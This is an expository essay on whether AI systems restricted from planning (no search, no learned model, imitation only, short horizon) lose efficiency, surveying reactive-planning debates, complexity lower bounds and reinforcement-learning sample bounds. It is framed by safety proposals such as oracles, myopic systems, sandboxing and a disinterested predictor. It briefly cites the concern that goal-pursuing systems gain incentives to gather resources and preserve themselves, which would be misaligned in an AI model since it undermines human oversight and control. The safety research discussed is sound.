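# Do AI systems designed not to plan pay an unavoidable efficiency cost?

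## What does it mean for an AI system not to plan, and how is the cost measured?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing among actions based on predictions of their results. A chess program plans when it compares the positions that different moves would produce. Many useful systems do not plan. A thermostat reacts to temperature, a weather model predicts without acting, and a program trained on recordings of human drivers imitates their driving. How much such systems lose by not planning is an old technical question, and AI safety has given it practical importance.

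Safety researchers' interest in systems that don't plan comes from a worry about systems that pursue goals over long periods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses two alternatives. "Oracles" would answer questions, possibly at a superhuman level, without pursuing their own goals. "Myopic" systems would optimise only for immediate or near-term reward, so they might at least partly avoid the incentives to gather resources and preserve themselves. A related proposal, the Scientist AI of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would keep general intelligence but drop goals and the means to act on them. All of these proposals are weaker if the resulting systems are much less capable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this loss, often known as a safety tax, a central failure mode of Scientist AI, because decision makers have strong incentives to use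 something else even if the system is safe. That argument depends on a forecast that the loss will be substantial, and checking the forecast requires knowing exactly what the designer has given up and what units to measure the loss in.

### A robot, a key and a locked door

In one example, two rooms sit side by side, each three cells by three cells, with a single locked door in the middle of the wall between them. A robot starts in the left room, in the cell next to the door. The key is in a far corner of that room, and the goal is in a far corner of the right room. Four of the robot's five actions move it one cell in one of four directions. The fifth, "use", picks up the key if the robot is standing on it, and unlocks the door if the robot is next to it and has the key.

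Researchers use puzzles of this kind as benchmarks. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a version called DoorKey as particularly challenging, because the robot must take a very long sequence of actions before it reaches any large reward. The pick-up action works in only a few situations, and the action that opens the door works in exactly one.

The puzzle illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn by trying actions and favouring those that lead to more reward. A *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. In this puzzle, that means the robot's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. There are 37 states (nine positions without the key, nine with the key and a locked door, and nineteen once the door is open, counting the doorway). The *reward* is a number that follows each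 action. Here it is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, including picking up the key. The key-and-door grid in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) likewise gives no reward for the key or the door. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the robot's action from what it observes. A *world model* predicts what happens next, given a state and an action.

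A *value function* gives the total reward that the robot can expect from a state onwards under a given policy. In the common discounted form it is the average of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after, and γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that shrinks later rewards. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which consequences count. It can be a hard limit, or it can fade out gradually: Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9. The shortest solution to the puzzle takes 13 actions: three moves to the key, one to pick it up, three back, one to unlock, and five to the goal. With γ at 0.9, the starting state is therefore worth 0.9¹², or about 0.28.

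The robot can solve the puzzle with a lookup table that has a row for each of the 36 states other than the goal. The row for "beside the door, no key" contains a move away from the door. The row for "beside the door, key in hand, door locked" contains "use". The robot finds the row for its current state and takes the action listed there, without comparing possible futures. This policy is *reactive*, meaning that it computes its action directly from the current input in a small, fixed number of steps.

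The other way is search, in which the robot stores a world model instead of a table and simulates sequences of actions until one reaches the goal. Trying every sequence of 13 actions would mean simulating about 1.2 billion (5¹³) of them. If the robot keeps a list of the states it has already reached in simulation, it needs at most 180 predictions, five for each of the 36 states.

Both robots walk the same 13 steps, so someone watching could not tell them apart. They behave differently if a crate blocks a cell on the usual route. The searching robot can add the crate to its model and compute a way round, but the table robot keeps walking into the crate until somebody rewrites the table.

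### Four restrictions that go by one name

"Not planning" can mean at least four things: no search when acting, no learned world model, learning only by imitation, or a short horizon. A designer can impose any one of these without the other three, as four versions of the grid robot show.

| Grid robot | No search when acting | No learned world model | Imitation only | Short horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
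| Learns the rules of the grid, plans in simulation, stores the results in a table, then acts from the table | obeys | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| Searches all the way to the goal, using rules that a programmer supplied | breaks | obeys | breaks | breaks |
| Learns the rules from an expert's recordings, without reward, and searches for the route that best matches them | breaks | breaks | obeys | breaks |
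| Learns the rules by trial, searches, but counts only the next five steps | breaks | breaks | breaks | obeys |

The top row depends on a distinction about when planning happens. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe *decision-time planning* as computation that outputs one action for the current state, after which the system usually discards its intermediate estimates. In *background planning*, the system uses simulated experience to improve stored estimates for many states, then queries them when it acts. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, gives examples of each. MuZero, a game-playing program, searches a tree of possible futures at every step. Dreamer trains with a learned model but acts without search. A ban on search at the moment of acting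 would rule out MuZero but not Dreamer, even though planning shaped the behaviour of both.

Such a ban would not obviously reduce efficiency by much. Alver and Precup found that decision-time planning did worse than background planning when both methods took their classical forms. In their modern forms, decision-time planning did as well or better, both when the system was still learning its model and when it had to transfer to new tasks. The experiments were small and illustrative, but they are enough to show that neither style is inherently better.

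The ban on learned models also fails to rule out planning. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches heavily but doesn't need to learn a world model, because its programmers supplied the rules of the game. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) therefore classes it as using a known model. *Model-free* methods learn a policy or values directly from experience, without estimating how the world responds to actions, but this restriction applies only to the training procedure. If the policy is a large neural network, model-free training doesn't prevent it from developing internal calculations that predict and compare outcomes.

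Imitation has a similar gap. A robot that copies recordings of an expert fetching the key receives no reward, and it may only look up what the expert did. Its actions still serve a goal 13 steps away, because the expert chose them with that goal in mind.

With a horizon of five steps, the robot in the bottom row has no reason to fetch the key. Until it unlocks the door, no sequence of five actions earns any reward, so every action looks equally good. Once the door is unlocked, the robot is five moves from the goal and heads straight there. A designer could add a reward for picking up the key, but the designer would then be planning ahead for the robot.

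A short horizon is also different from a shallow search. A robot that searches only one step ahead can still pursue a distant reward if it scores the next state with a value function that accounts for that reward. Limiting search depth reduces computation, but proponents of myopic AI care about limiting the horizon because that changes what the system is optimising for.

### Planning, goals and autonomy

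The four restrictions all differ from having no goals and from needing a person's approval to act. A route-finder that prints the 13 steps for a person to carry out is planning without acting, and it accepts whatever destination the user types in. The table robot acts unattended without planning.

A *goal-directed* system acts to bring about certain outcomes and adapts when its usual route is blocked. Search is an efficient way to get that adaptability, but a large enough lookup table would also provide it, with extra rows for every cell that a crate might occupy. Removing search therefore does not necessarily remove goal-directed behaviour, and a safety argument based on the absence of search needs an extra step to show that the system is not goal-directed.

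*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties, each of which designers can limit, and regards systems that have all three as the hardest to align or control. Its idea of limiting autonomy includes "sandboxing", which restricts the ways a system can directly affect the world but leaves its ability to plan intact.

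A designer can also separate prediction from decision-making within a single system. In the design of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a predictor gives answers that do not depend on their effects, while audited code or people around it decide what to look up and what to do. The paper offers this partly as a reply to the objection that non-agentic systems would be at a disadvantage because competitive AI must run experiments and gather information. The reply seems right about information-gathering, though the paper leaves the design of a full agent outside its scope. Whether such a design plans also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the surrounding code uses the predictor to forecast the outcomes of several actions and then picks the best action, the whole system plans, even though the predictor does not.

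### What the cost is paid in

The cost of not planning is whatever a restriction adds to the bill, or takes off the result, compared with the best system that is free of it. The bill has several lines:

- experience, meaning trials or demonstrations (the amount needed to reach a given quality of behaviour is the *sample complexity*)
- computation during training
- computation for each decision
- the size of the network or table
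- final performance, if the restricted system never catches up

A system that uses less of one resource often uses more of another. Suppose the grid robot learns by a simple model-free rule, which moves the value of each action towards the reward it earned plus the value of the state it led to. After the first success, only the last of the 13 actions has a positive value. After the second, the last two do. If the robot keeps repeating the same route, the first action doesn't gain a positive value until the thirteenth success. A robot that also records what each action did can replay the route backwards in simulation after a single success and update all 13 values at once. It needs twelve fewer successful runs, but more computation and memory. Zhao describes planning as trading computation for sample efficiency.

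The example somewhat overstates the case for planning. Other model-free rules carry a reward back over many steps at a time and close much of the gap without a world model.

Working without a model can save memory. If every action might have a random outcome, a complete model of the grid needs a probability for each combination of state, action and next state, or 6,660 numbers (36 × 5 × 37). Storing a value for each state and action takes 180. Chen and colleagues define a method as model-free if it uses substantially less memory than a full model would need. They say the model-based approach can often achieve the best possible sample complexity, but that it uses more memory and computation.

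Designers can also shift computation from when the system acts to when it is trained. *Amortised planning* trains a network to directly output the answers that a search would have found. This makes sense when the system faces many decisions or must respond quickly. But the network has to be large enough to hold the answers, and it may not have an answer for a situation that training did not cover. Zhao notes that background planning cannot immediately adapt behaviour in the states that the system encounters, which is the same difficulty as in the crate problem.

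A comparison between a planner and a non-planner therefore means little unless the experimenter states which resources were held equal. The robot that replays its experience looks far better when both get the same number of trials, but the simple learner might win when both get the same computing time and there is no limit on trials.

Some losses, such as those caused by a lack of memory, should not be attributed to the lack of planning. In the key-and-door grid of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, the robot sees only a five-by-five square in front of it. A policy that uses only the current view must treat two places that look alike in the same way, even if they call for different actions. The policy lacks memory of where the robot has been, and adding search without memory would not fix that.

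### What would make the cost unavoidable

When a planner beats a non-planner in an experiment, the result shows that one particular non-planner pays a cost. The cost is unavoidable only if every system that obeys the restriction pays it, including systems that nobody has built. Establishing that takes a *lower bound*: a proof that no system of the given kind can do better than a certain amount. Chen and colleagues judge learning algorithms against "minimax" lower bounds, which concern the best that any algorithm can guarantee on the worst task in a class. For a restriction on planning, the claim to prove has the form

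(lowest worst-case cost among restricted systems) > (lowest worst-case cost among all systems).

Showing that a system loses efficiency by not planning requires a lower bound on the resources restricted systems need and a smaller upper bound for unrestricted systems. A large lower bound for restricted systems is not enough, because the task may be just as hard for unrestricted ones.

A lower bound on cost must hold for every method, so the cost of one method does not establish it. The crude search above examined 1.2 billion sequences, but a slightly better search needed 180 predictions. The same caution applies to tables. A building with 20 doors, each either open or locked, has 2²⁰ combinations, over a million, and a table needs separate rows for each. Moerland and colleagues point out that tables for world models grow exponentially with the number of dimensions of the state, and that neural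 networks and other approximations need fewer parameters because they generalise between states. The same is true of policies. A short rule such as "fetch the key to the next locked door on the way" might replace most of the million sets of rows, and it would still be reactive. Showing that reactive policies must be huge requires ruling out every such short rule.

The restriction must also limit the system's size and its number of computing steps for the question to be meaningful. A table of unlimited size can match the searching robot action for action wherever the state is fully visible, with no loss in final performance. A network with unlimited layers can carry out an entire search between input and output, so it is reactive only in a technical sense. The class of tasks also has to be specified, since a bound for the worst task in a very broad class may have little bearing on the tasks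 people want done.

Finally, how fast a restricted system's need for extra experience grows with the horizon matters more than whether it needs any extra at all. If it needs ten times as much experience as a planner at every horizon, a developer who cared enough could provide it. If the multiple grows with the square of the horizon, a task ten times as long makes it a hundred times as large, which is difficult but not always prohibitive. If the multiple doubles with each extra step, it is about 8,000 for the 13-step puzzle and about 10³⁹ for a task of 130 steps, which is more than any developer could provide.

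## Can stored reactions replace planning?

A robot that isn't allowed to search when it acts must store its answers in advance. An unlimited table could hold them all, but real storage is limited, so the efficiency lost by banning search depends on how much storage the answers need. Roboticists argued in the 1980s about how much that is, and complexity theorists later proved part of the answer.

### Robots that consult the world

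Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, disputed the assumption that a robot needs an internal description of its surroundings. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. On this view, the robot's main job is to sense the world in the right way and often enough.

Brooks's robots ran on layers of simple rules, each connecting sensors to motors. In a robot called Allen, the bottom layer steered away from obstacles, a second layer picked a random heading about every ten seconds, and a third headed for distant places. The bottom layer kept working whatever the upper layers did. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, showed how little computation this design needs. Each had four yes-or-no infrared sensors and could wander, avoid obstacles and follow a moving object without hitting it. The whole program fitted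 on one chip with 256 logic gates, the components that combine yes-or-no signals. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, reported that his robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

These robots are good evidence that small circuits are enough for avoiding, wandering and chasing, where the sensors show nearly everything that matters to the next action. In the key-and-door puzzle, by contrast, a robot can see that the door is locked, but it can find out what fetching the key would do only by fetching it. Someone who already knows the solution has to write it into the rules.

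### The counting argument

Marcel Schoppers's *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987) describes a planner that receives only a goal and automatically produces a reaction for every situation it anticipates. His motivating example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocks them over. A fixed sequence of actions fails as soon as the baby intervenes, but a *universal plan* has a reaction ready for whatever arrangement of blocks results. This is background planning, because the planner solves search problems in advance and adds the results as rules for the system that acts (Schoppers 1989, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*).

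Matthew Ginsberg, a researcher at Stanford, replied in 1989 that universal plans would be far too large. In *Universal Planning*, he defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions, and compared the number of such functions with the number of circuits that could compute them.

Suppose a robot has 20 yes-or-no sensors, every combination of readings can occur, and the readings determine what the robot should do. The robot then faces 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations. If its only decision is whether to act or wait, a universal plan specifies one of those two choices for each situation, so the number of different plans is 2 to the power of 1,048,576.

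Each gate in Ginsberg's circuits has two inputs and is one of 16 types. With g gates, n sensors and a outputs, the number of different circuits is at most

16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ

because the designer chooses a type for every gate and a source for every input and output. For 20 sensors and one output, this number does not catch up with the number of plans until g reaches about 31,000. Circuits of 20,000 gates can produce fewer than one in 2³⁹⁶⁰⁰⁰ of the plans. The requirement nearly doubles with each additional sensor, so 40 sensors call for about 15 billion gates and 100 sensors for about 7 × 10²⁷. Making the actions coarser doesn't help, since the calculation already assumes the coarsest possible choice.

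Ginsberg's first example was stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! (362,880) situations. The second was chess, where shifting one piece by a square can change the right move completely. A universal plan for chess needs a response to every move the opponent might make, including the bad ones, while a human player can wait to see the opponent's move before working out a response.

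### Why "almost all" does not settle it

The count is correct, but it applies to far more than reactive robots. David Chapman, who had built reactive-looking systems at MIT, pointed out in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that the count doesn't depend on the inputs being sensor readings or the outputs being actions. He wrote that one could equally conclude that vision is impossible because it takes exponential computation in the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images are not arbitrary, and their regularities allow a much smaller computation.

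Ginsberg saw that the argument could also be used against planners. A computer running a planning program is also made of gates and can perform only a limited number of gate operations in a limited time, so it can't compute most of the possible mappings either. Ginsberg exempted planners because of an intuition that problems can yield to "figuring out what to do" and a belief that the environment is predictable. But a predictable environment also helps the designer of a reactive plan. The counting argument applies to both kinds of system, so it can't show that systems that don't plan are less efficient.

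Flipping a coin for each of the million situations would produce a typical mapping of the kind Ginsberg counted, but nobody wants a robot that behaves that way. Useful tasks have rules and a goal that somebody can write down, and such tasks are rare among all the possibilities. Descriptions of up to 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character, can specify fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰¹ tasks. Even if every one of those tasks had a compact reactive solution, almost all mappings would still need enormous circuits.

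Chapman also built a system, Blockhead, to solve a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies a stack of labelled blocks in a world of 45 blocks, which has about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and it acts correctly in every one. Its central circuit has 152 gates. A separate visual system keeps a handful of markers on points of interest, and Blockhead never represents the rest of the scene. It marks the bottom block of the stack it is copying, finds another block with the same letter, moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place, and moves its marker up one block.

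The 152 gates understate the size of the whole system, because Chapman gave the visual system direct access to the program's data about the blocks instead of making it process images. The markers are also a form of memory, so Blockhead's actions don't depend only on its current input. Ginsberg had complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem relied on sensors designed for that problem. This complaint applies less to Blockhead, since most of its visual operations are general-purpose. Blockhead is good evidence that the number of situations is a poor measure of difficulty, because copying a stack has a short method that ignores nearly everything about the arrangement.

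Schoppers (1989) defended universal plans on similar grounds in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, describing them as stored reactions to classes of situations that reduce the average time needed to choose a response but require more storage. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson later pointed out in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* that a reactive plan implicitly contains one plan for every state from which the goal is reachable. Those plans usually share many segments, and a short algorithm can often represent all of them.

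The two sides ended up closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that only store the results of earlier planning. He had never objected to preparing for all reasonably likely contingencies. The exchange left open whether a plan that covers every situation can be small when the task has simple rules.

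### No plan is small, fast and complete

The later theorems cover tasks with short descriptions, which the counting argument could not. In these theorems, "small" and "fast" mean that size and time grow polynomially, that is, no faster than a fixed power of the length of the task's description, such as its square or cube.

The theorems rest on a conjecture, widely held among complexity theorists, that the *polynomial hierarchy* does not collapse. The hierarchy is a series of increasingly hard classes of problems. The bottom level contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The next level adds problems of deciding whether something exists that a computer could quickly check, such as a seating plan that keeps every pair of enemies apart. The level above that adds problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply, and each further level adds another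 choice or reply. The hierarchy would collapse if the problems stopped getting harder at some level.

Selman (1994), in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity*, showed that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if small universal plans could always generate the shortest solution. This left open whether small plans could do well enough by taking longer routes. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, showed that unless the hierarchy collapses, no universal plan for planning tasks in general can be small, fast and complete, even if it can take any route to the goal. By complete, they mean only that the plan never proposes an impossible action, recognises the goal, and eventually reaches it from every state where a solution exists.

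The proof turns a standard hard puzzle into a planning task. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Solving it means finding values that satisfy every clause. In the planning version, some actions set a variable to true or false, and others tick off a clause that the chosen values satisfy. The goal is to have every possible clause ticked, and clauses that aren't in the given puzzle start out ticked.

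The available actions and the goal are therefore the same for all puzzles with n variables, and only the starting state differs, so one universal plan has to handle them all. Since there are at most 8n³ clauses, a solution never takes more than 8n³ + 2n actions, or 64,040 for 20 variables. If the plan were small and gave each action quickly, following it would solve every such puzzle quickly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already proved that small devices with this ability, one for each n, would make the hierarchy collapse.

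If the conjecture holds, no small and fast plan exists, so no amount of computing time or training data could produce one. The difficulty arises even when solutions are short and rules are simple, as in the tasks that the proof uses, where no action undoes anything or has more than two preconditions.

Jonsson and colleagues also showed that the problem becomes trivial if either limit goes. Without the size limit, the designer can store everything in a decision tree. With 20 yes-or-no facts, the system asks 20 questions and arrives at one of about a million stored actions. Without the time limit, the system can compute a shortest route from the current state, take the first step, forget the rest and start again. Judged by its inputs and outputs this is a universal plan, since it maps each state to one action, but it works by planning. (The routes have to be the shortest ones. Otherwise the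 system might choose a route that begins by flipping a switch on, then a different route that begins by flipping it off, and go on like that forever.)

The theorem also applies to a planner that has to answer in polynomial time. Banning search removes the option of using more time instead of a larger system. In a puzzle with 20 variables, a searching program can try all 1,048,576 combinations within seconds, reusing the same small piece of code each time. A circuit that tests all the combinations side by side needs billions of gates, and a table with a row for every possible puzzle would need up to 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ rows. With 200 variables there are about 10⁶⁰ combinations, so exhaustive search fails too. Planning helps most on tasks that are small enough to search and too varied to store.

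A third inefficiency arises when the robot searches for the goal by acting in the world instead of computing a route first. Jonsson and colleagues considered domains in which the robot can undo every action, and a plan that takes a random available action at each step until it reaches the goal. This plan is tiny and fast, and it finds the goal with any desired probability short of certainty. But for 20 yes-or-no facts and 90 per cent confidence, their general bound on the number of steps is about 6 × 10¹⁸.

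### Simple rules and complicated values

Most reactive policies are now neural networks, which pass each input through a fixed number of layers. Such a network resembles a circuit of fixed depth, where depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Several theorists have used this resemblance to ask whether a world model, a policy or a value function is hardest to fit into a network.

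*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes an early example, a task that Kefan Dong and colleagues constructed in 2020. The state is a number between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and the graph of the rule for the next state is made of a few straight lines. The graph of the value function needs exponentially many. Applying a rule repeatedly can produce this kind of growth. For example, applying a two-piece zigzag ten times, each time to the previous output, can produce a graph with 1,024 pieces. A planner only has to store the original rule and apply it repeatedly.

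Zhu and colleagues used circuits because they wanted a measure that would apply to any function a computer can store. In their simplest task, the state is a row of n bits, each action flips two of them, and the reward comes when all are 0. Small circuits of fixed depth can compute these rules. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the reward can be reached from 1100 but not from 1000. To know whether a state has any value, a system must therefore work out whether the number of 1s is even. Fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates provably need more than polynomial size to do this. The paper extends the result to a much broader class of tasks.

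However, the task has a very simple policy, which is to flip any two of the remaining 1s. A small fixed-depth circuit can do this, so a reactive system can perform just as well without computing the value. The gap also depends on the type of circuit. Neural network units can add up their inputs, and two layers of them are enough to tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even. With ordinary gates, a chain of 19 "exclusive or" gates can check 20 bits if the designer allows more depth.

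Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments on five simulated robots, including a hopper, a walker and a four-legged "ant". They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to reproduce each robot's physics, its reward and its value function. The error was consistently much larger for the value function. This result supports their view that values are harder to represent in practice, but it is weak evidence that acting well requires a model, because the data came from an agent trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a model-free method whose policy acts without search.

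Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies too. They built two families of tasks whose rules a small network with a fixed number of layers can represent. The first family encodes the same kind of true-or-false puzzle that Jonsson and colleagues used. Its best policy and value function are both as hard to compute as the puzzle, and under standard conjectures no fixed-depth network of polynomial size can represent either. The second family encodes the problem of computing a given circuit's output. In that family, the best policy is easy to represent and only the value function is hard.

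From these results, Feng and Zhong suggest that models are the easiest to represent, then policies, then values. This ranking can't be a general law. In a game with very complicated physics where the best move is always to press the same button, the policy is much simpler than the model. For a system that acts without search, the relevant finding is that simple rules in the first family lead to a policy that won't fit in a network of fixed depth. The fixed depth matters because extra layers, or intermediate steps that a language model writes out before answering, allow a longer chain of computation.

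### Poor approximations and ordinary tasks

In the worst cases, a small network cannot even come close to perfect behaviour. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) describes a fixed family of tasks whose good policies have no compact form in any of the standard parametric representations, although the tasks themselves are compact because each state variable depends on only a few others. The result covers policies that fall short of the best by a polynomial factor. With 20 variables and a factor equal to the number of variables squared, for instance, that would include a policy that earned 1/400 of the achievable reward.

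Accepting a less than optimal solution can still make a particular task much easier. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, proved that finding the shortest solution is a hard problem in the best-known version of the blocks world. They traced the difficulty to a specific kind of deadlock between blocks and found that a simple step-by-step strategy gives the shortest solution when there are no deadlocks. A robot that accepts longer solutions can put every misplaced block on the table and then build the stacks from the bottom up. This reactive rule moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any solution must move each of them at least once, so the rule never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves.

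The theorem of Jonsson and colleagues covers only plans that must succeed from every solvable starting state, so it does not rule out a small plan that succeeds from 99 per cent of the states a robot meets. Ginsberg accepted approximate plans for tasks such as playing a video game, where fast reactions matter more than perfect ones. He still objected that such plans are inflexible, because a system with a stored plan has no good way to use extra time to improve an important decision.

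The proofs don't establish how often real tasks resemble the hard families. Zhu and colleagues list as unsolved whether a task drawn at random would show the gap between rules and values, and how complex these functions typically are. Until someone answers these questions, the evidence has to come from measurements, and chess is a convenient place to make them because networks can play it with or without search.

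## Does learning without a model take more experience?

The results on stored reactions apply to designers who already know a task's rules and want to fit good behaviour into limited space. A robot that starts without the rules has to learn from experience which actions work. If its designer bans learned world models, it has to use a model-free method, and any extra trials it then needs to behave equally well are a loss of efficiency caused by the ban.

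Many practitioners expect learning without a model to take more experience. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) describes a common rule of thumb that model-free methods need more data but end up performing better, because errors in a learned model can mislead the planner. A model-based learner may need less data because it gets more feedback from each trial, since it can check its prediction of everything that happened and not only of the reward. But it may need more, because a model usually has more parameters than a policy and the learner may waste data on parts of the world that don't matter.

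### How to read a bound

Theorists usually begin with a finite world of S states and A actions, where an action can have random outcomes. In the simplest setting, the learner can pick any state and action, and a simulator returns one random next state, which counts as one sample. Each reward is between 0 and 1, so with discount factor γ, no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). The learner succeeds if, with high probability, its policy's value is within ε of the best possible value from every state.

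Leaving out constants and logarithms, Chen and colleagues give the number of samples that this takes as

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

Doubling the number of states doubles the experience required, and halving the permitted error quadruples it. Making the effective horizon ten times as long multiplies it by a thousand.

At least one algorithm succeeds on every task in the class with this many samples (an upper bound), and none can guarantee success with substantially fewer (a lower bound). To prove a lower bound, theorists typically construct a set of tasks that produce almost identical data but require different actions. With too little data, any learner will mistake one of these tasks for another.

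Two upper bounds can't show that one algorithm is slower than another, because the larger bound may only reflect a cruder proof. For example, Chen and colleagues analyze a learner that uses an estimated model to calculate the value of a fixed policy. Their simplest analysis gives a sample requirement proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, while a more careful analysis of how random errors build up gives 1/(1 − γ)³ for the same algorithm. Showing that an algorithm is slow requires a task on which it actually needs the extra samples.

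These bounds all describe the hardest task in a class. For the grid robot, with 36 states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 18 million samples. But every action in that grid has one fixed outcome, so a robot that knows this can learn all the rules by trying each of the 180 state-action pairs once. The formula's number is much larger because it also covers worlds of the same size whose outcomes are random and much harder to learn.

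### Small finite worlds

A simple model-based method achieves the optimal rate. It samples every action in every state equally often, counts how often each outcome occurs, and computes the best policy for a world with exactly those frequencies. Earlier proofs that this works at every level of accuracy required the learner to add small random changes to the rewards. Chen and colleagues credit Zurek and Chen with showing in 2025 that these changes are unnecessary.

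A planner can find a nearly optimal policy even when its estimated model is inaccurate. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed per action does not depend on the number of states. In a world with a million states, a few thousand samples of an action are too few to estimate a million probabilities accurately, but the errors largely cancel when the planner averages the values of the possible outcomes.

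The best-known model-free algorithm is Q-learning, a version of the grid example's simple learning rule that values the next state by its best action. Wang, Yan and Fan (2022) found in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model* that the experience required is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)³ for the model-based method and 1/(1 − γ)⁴ for plain Q-learning. Both exponents are tight. Q-learning therefore needs more experience by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), which grows in proportion to the horizon and is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

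The comparison also covers some very large worlds, where K known features of a state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. K then replaces SA in both formulas, and Q-learning's relative disadvantage stays the same. Having many states therefore does not by itself make learning without a model relatively worse, at least if the designer can supply suitable features.

Q-learning seems to need extra experience because of how it chooses between actions. It has to pick the largest of several noisy estimates, and the largest one tends to be too high. Temporal-difference learning, a related model-free method, makes the same kind of small updates but only estimates the value of a fixed policy, so it doesn't have to make this choice. Chen and colleagues prove that it achieves the optimal rate at every level of accuracy, extending an earlier result that covered only small errors.

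Better model-free algorithms can avoid needing more experience, at least when the required accuracy is high. Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, achieved the 1/(1 − γ)³ rate with a technique called variance reduction. Their algorithm learns a rough value function as a reference, then uses new samples to estimate only how far the true values differ from it. These differences are small, so they add less noise than the full values would. The algorithm had no simulator and had to explore through its own actions. At the time, its guarantee was better than any known for a model-based method in that setting.

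The result holds only for very small ε. For larger ε, Zhang and colleagues proved a weaker rate of 1/(1 − γ)⁵·⁵. According to Chen and colleagues, it was still unknown in November 2026 whether a model-free method can be optimal at every accuracy and still save memory. The hundredfold increase in experience at γ = 0.99 therefore applies to plain Q-learning, and nobody has shown that it applies to all model-free methods. A smaller increase may remain when data are scarce.

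Model-free methods save more memory as the number of states grows. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, a full model has a billion entries, whereas Q-learning stores 100,000 numbers. If a simulator can generate experience quickly, a developer might reasonably accept needing a hundred times as many samples to save that memory. But a robot with a learned model can reuse it for a new goal without new trials. The bounds cover only the samples needed for one goal, so they don't reflect this advantage.

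### Controlling a machine with many parts

The gap can also grow with the number of dimensions. Tu and Recht studied the *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard problem in control theory. The state is a list of n numbers, such as the positions and speeds of a machine's parts, and the controller sets d inputs, such as motor forces. The next state is a linear function of the current state and inputs, plus random noise. The penalty rises with the square of the distance from the target.

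The model-based learner fits the linear function to its data and computes the best controller for the fitted function. The model-free learner uses *policy gradient*, which adds random noise to the inputs and shifts the controller towards the inputs that led to lower costs. Its efficiency depends heavily on the *baseline*, an expected cost that the learner subtracts from the observed cost to measure whether an input did better or worse than usual.

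Tu and Recht calculated how many more trials policy gradient needs for a simple family of these tasks. The example below has 10 state variables, 5 inputs and trials of T = 100 steps, with constants omitted.

| Baseline | Trials needed, relative to the model-based method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectively none | T²n² | 1,000,000 |
| True value of each state | Tn | 1,000 |
| True advantage of each input over the controller's usual choice | d | 5 |

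The table presumably understates how many trials the model-free method needs, because Tu and Recht gave it the true values or advantages. Computing those requires knowing how the machine responds, which a model-free learner doesn't know, so it would have to estimate them.

Learning without a model does not save memory in exchange for the extra experience it needs. In the example, a model takes 150 numbers, while the coefficients that give the value of each state and input take 225. The model-based learner needs less experience because after every step it gets 10 measurements from the next state, all of which help it estimate the dynamics, whereas policy gradient reduces what happened to a single number, the cost.

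These results apply to particular algorithms in the limit of many trials, and the policy-gradient result also assumes a specific schedule of step sizes. Neither that result nor the one for Q-learning rules out that a better model-free method could close the gap.

### A lock that shows its mistakes

*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some tasks, any model-free learner needs experience that grows exponentially with the horizon, whereas a model-based learner needs only a polynomial amount. The result covers every method that meets the paper's definition of model-free, including those nobody has invented yet.

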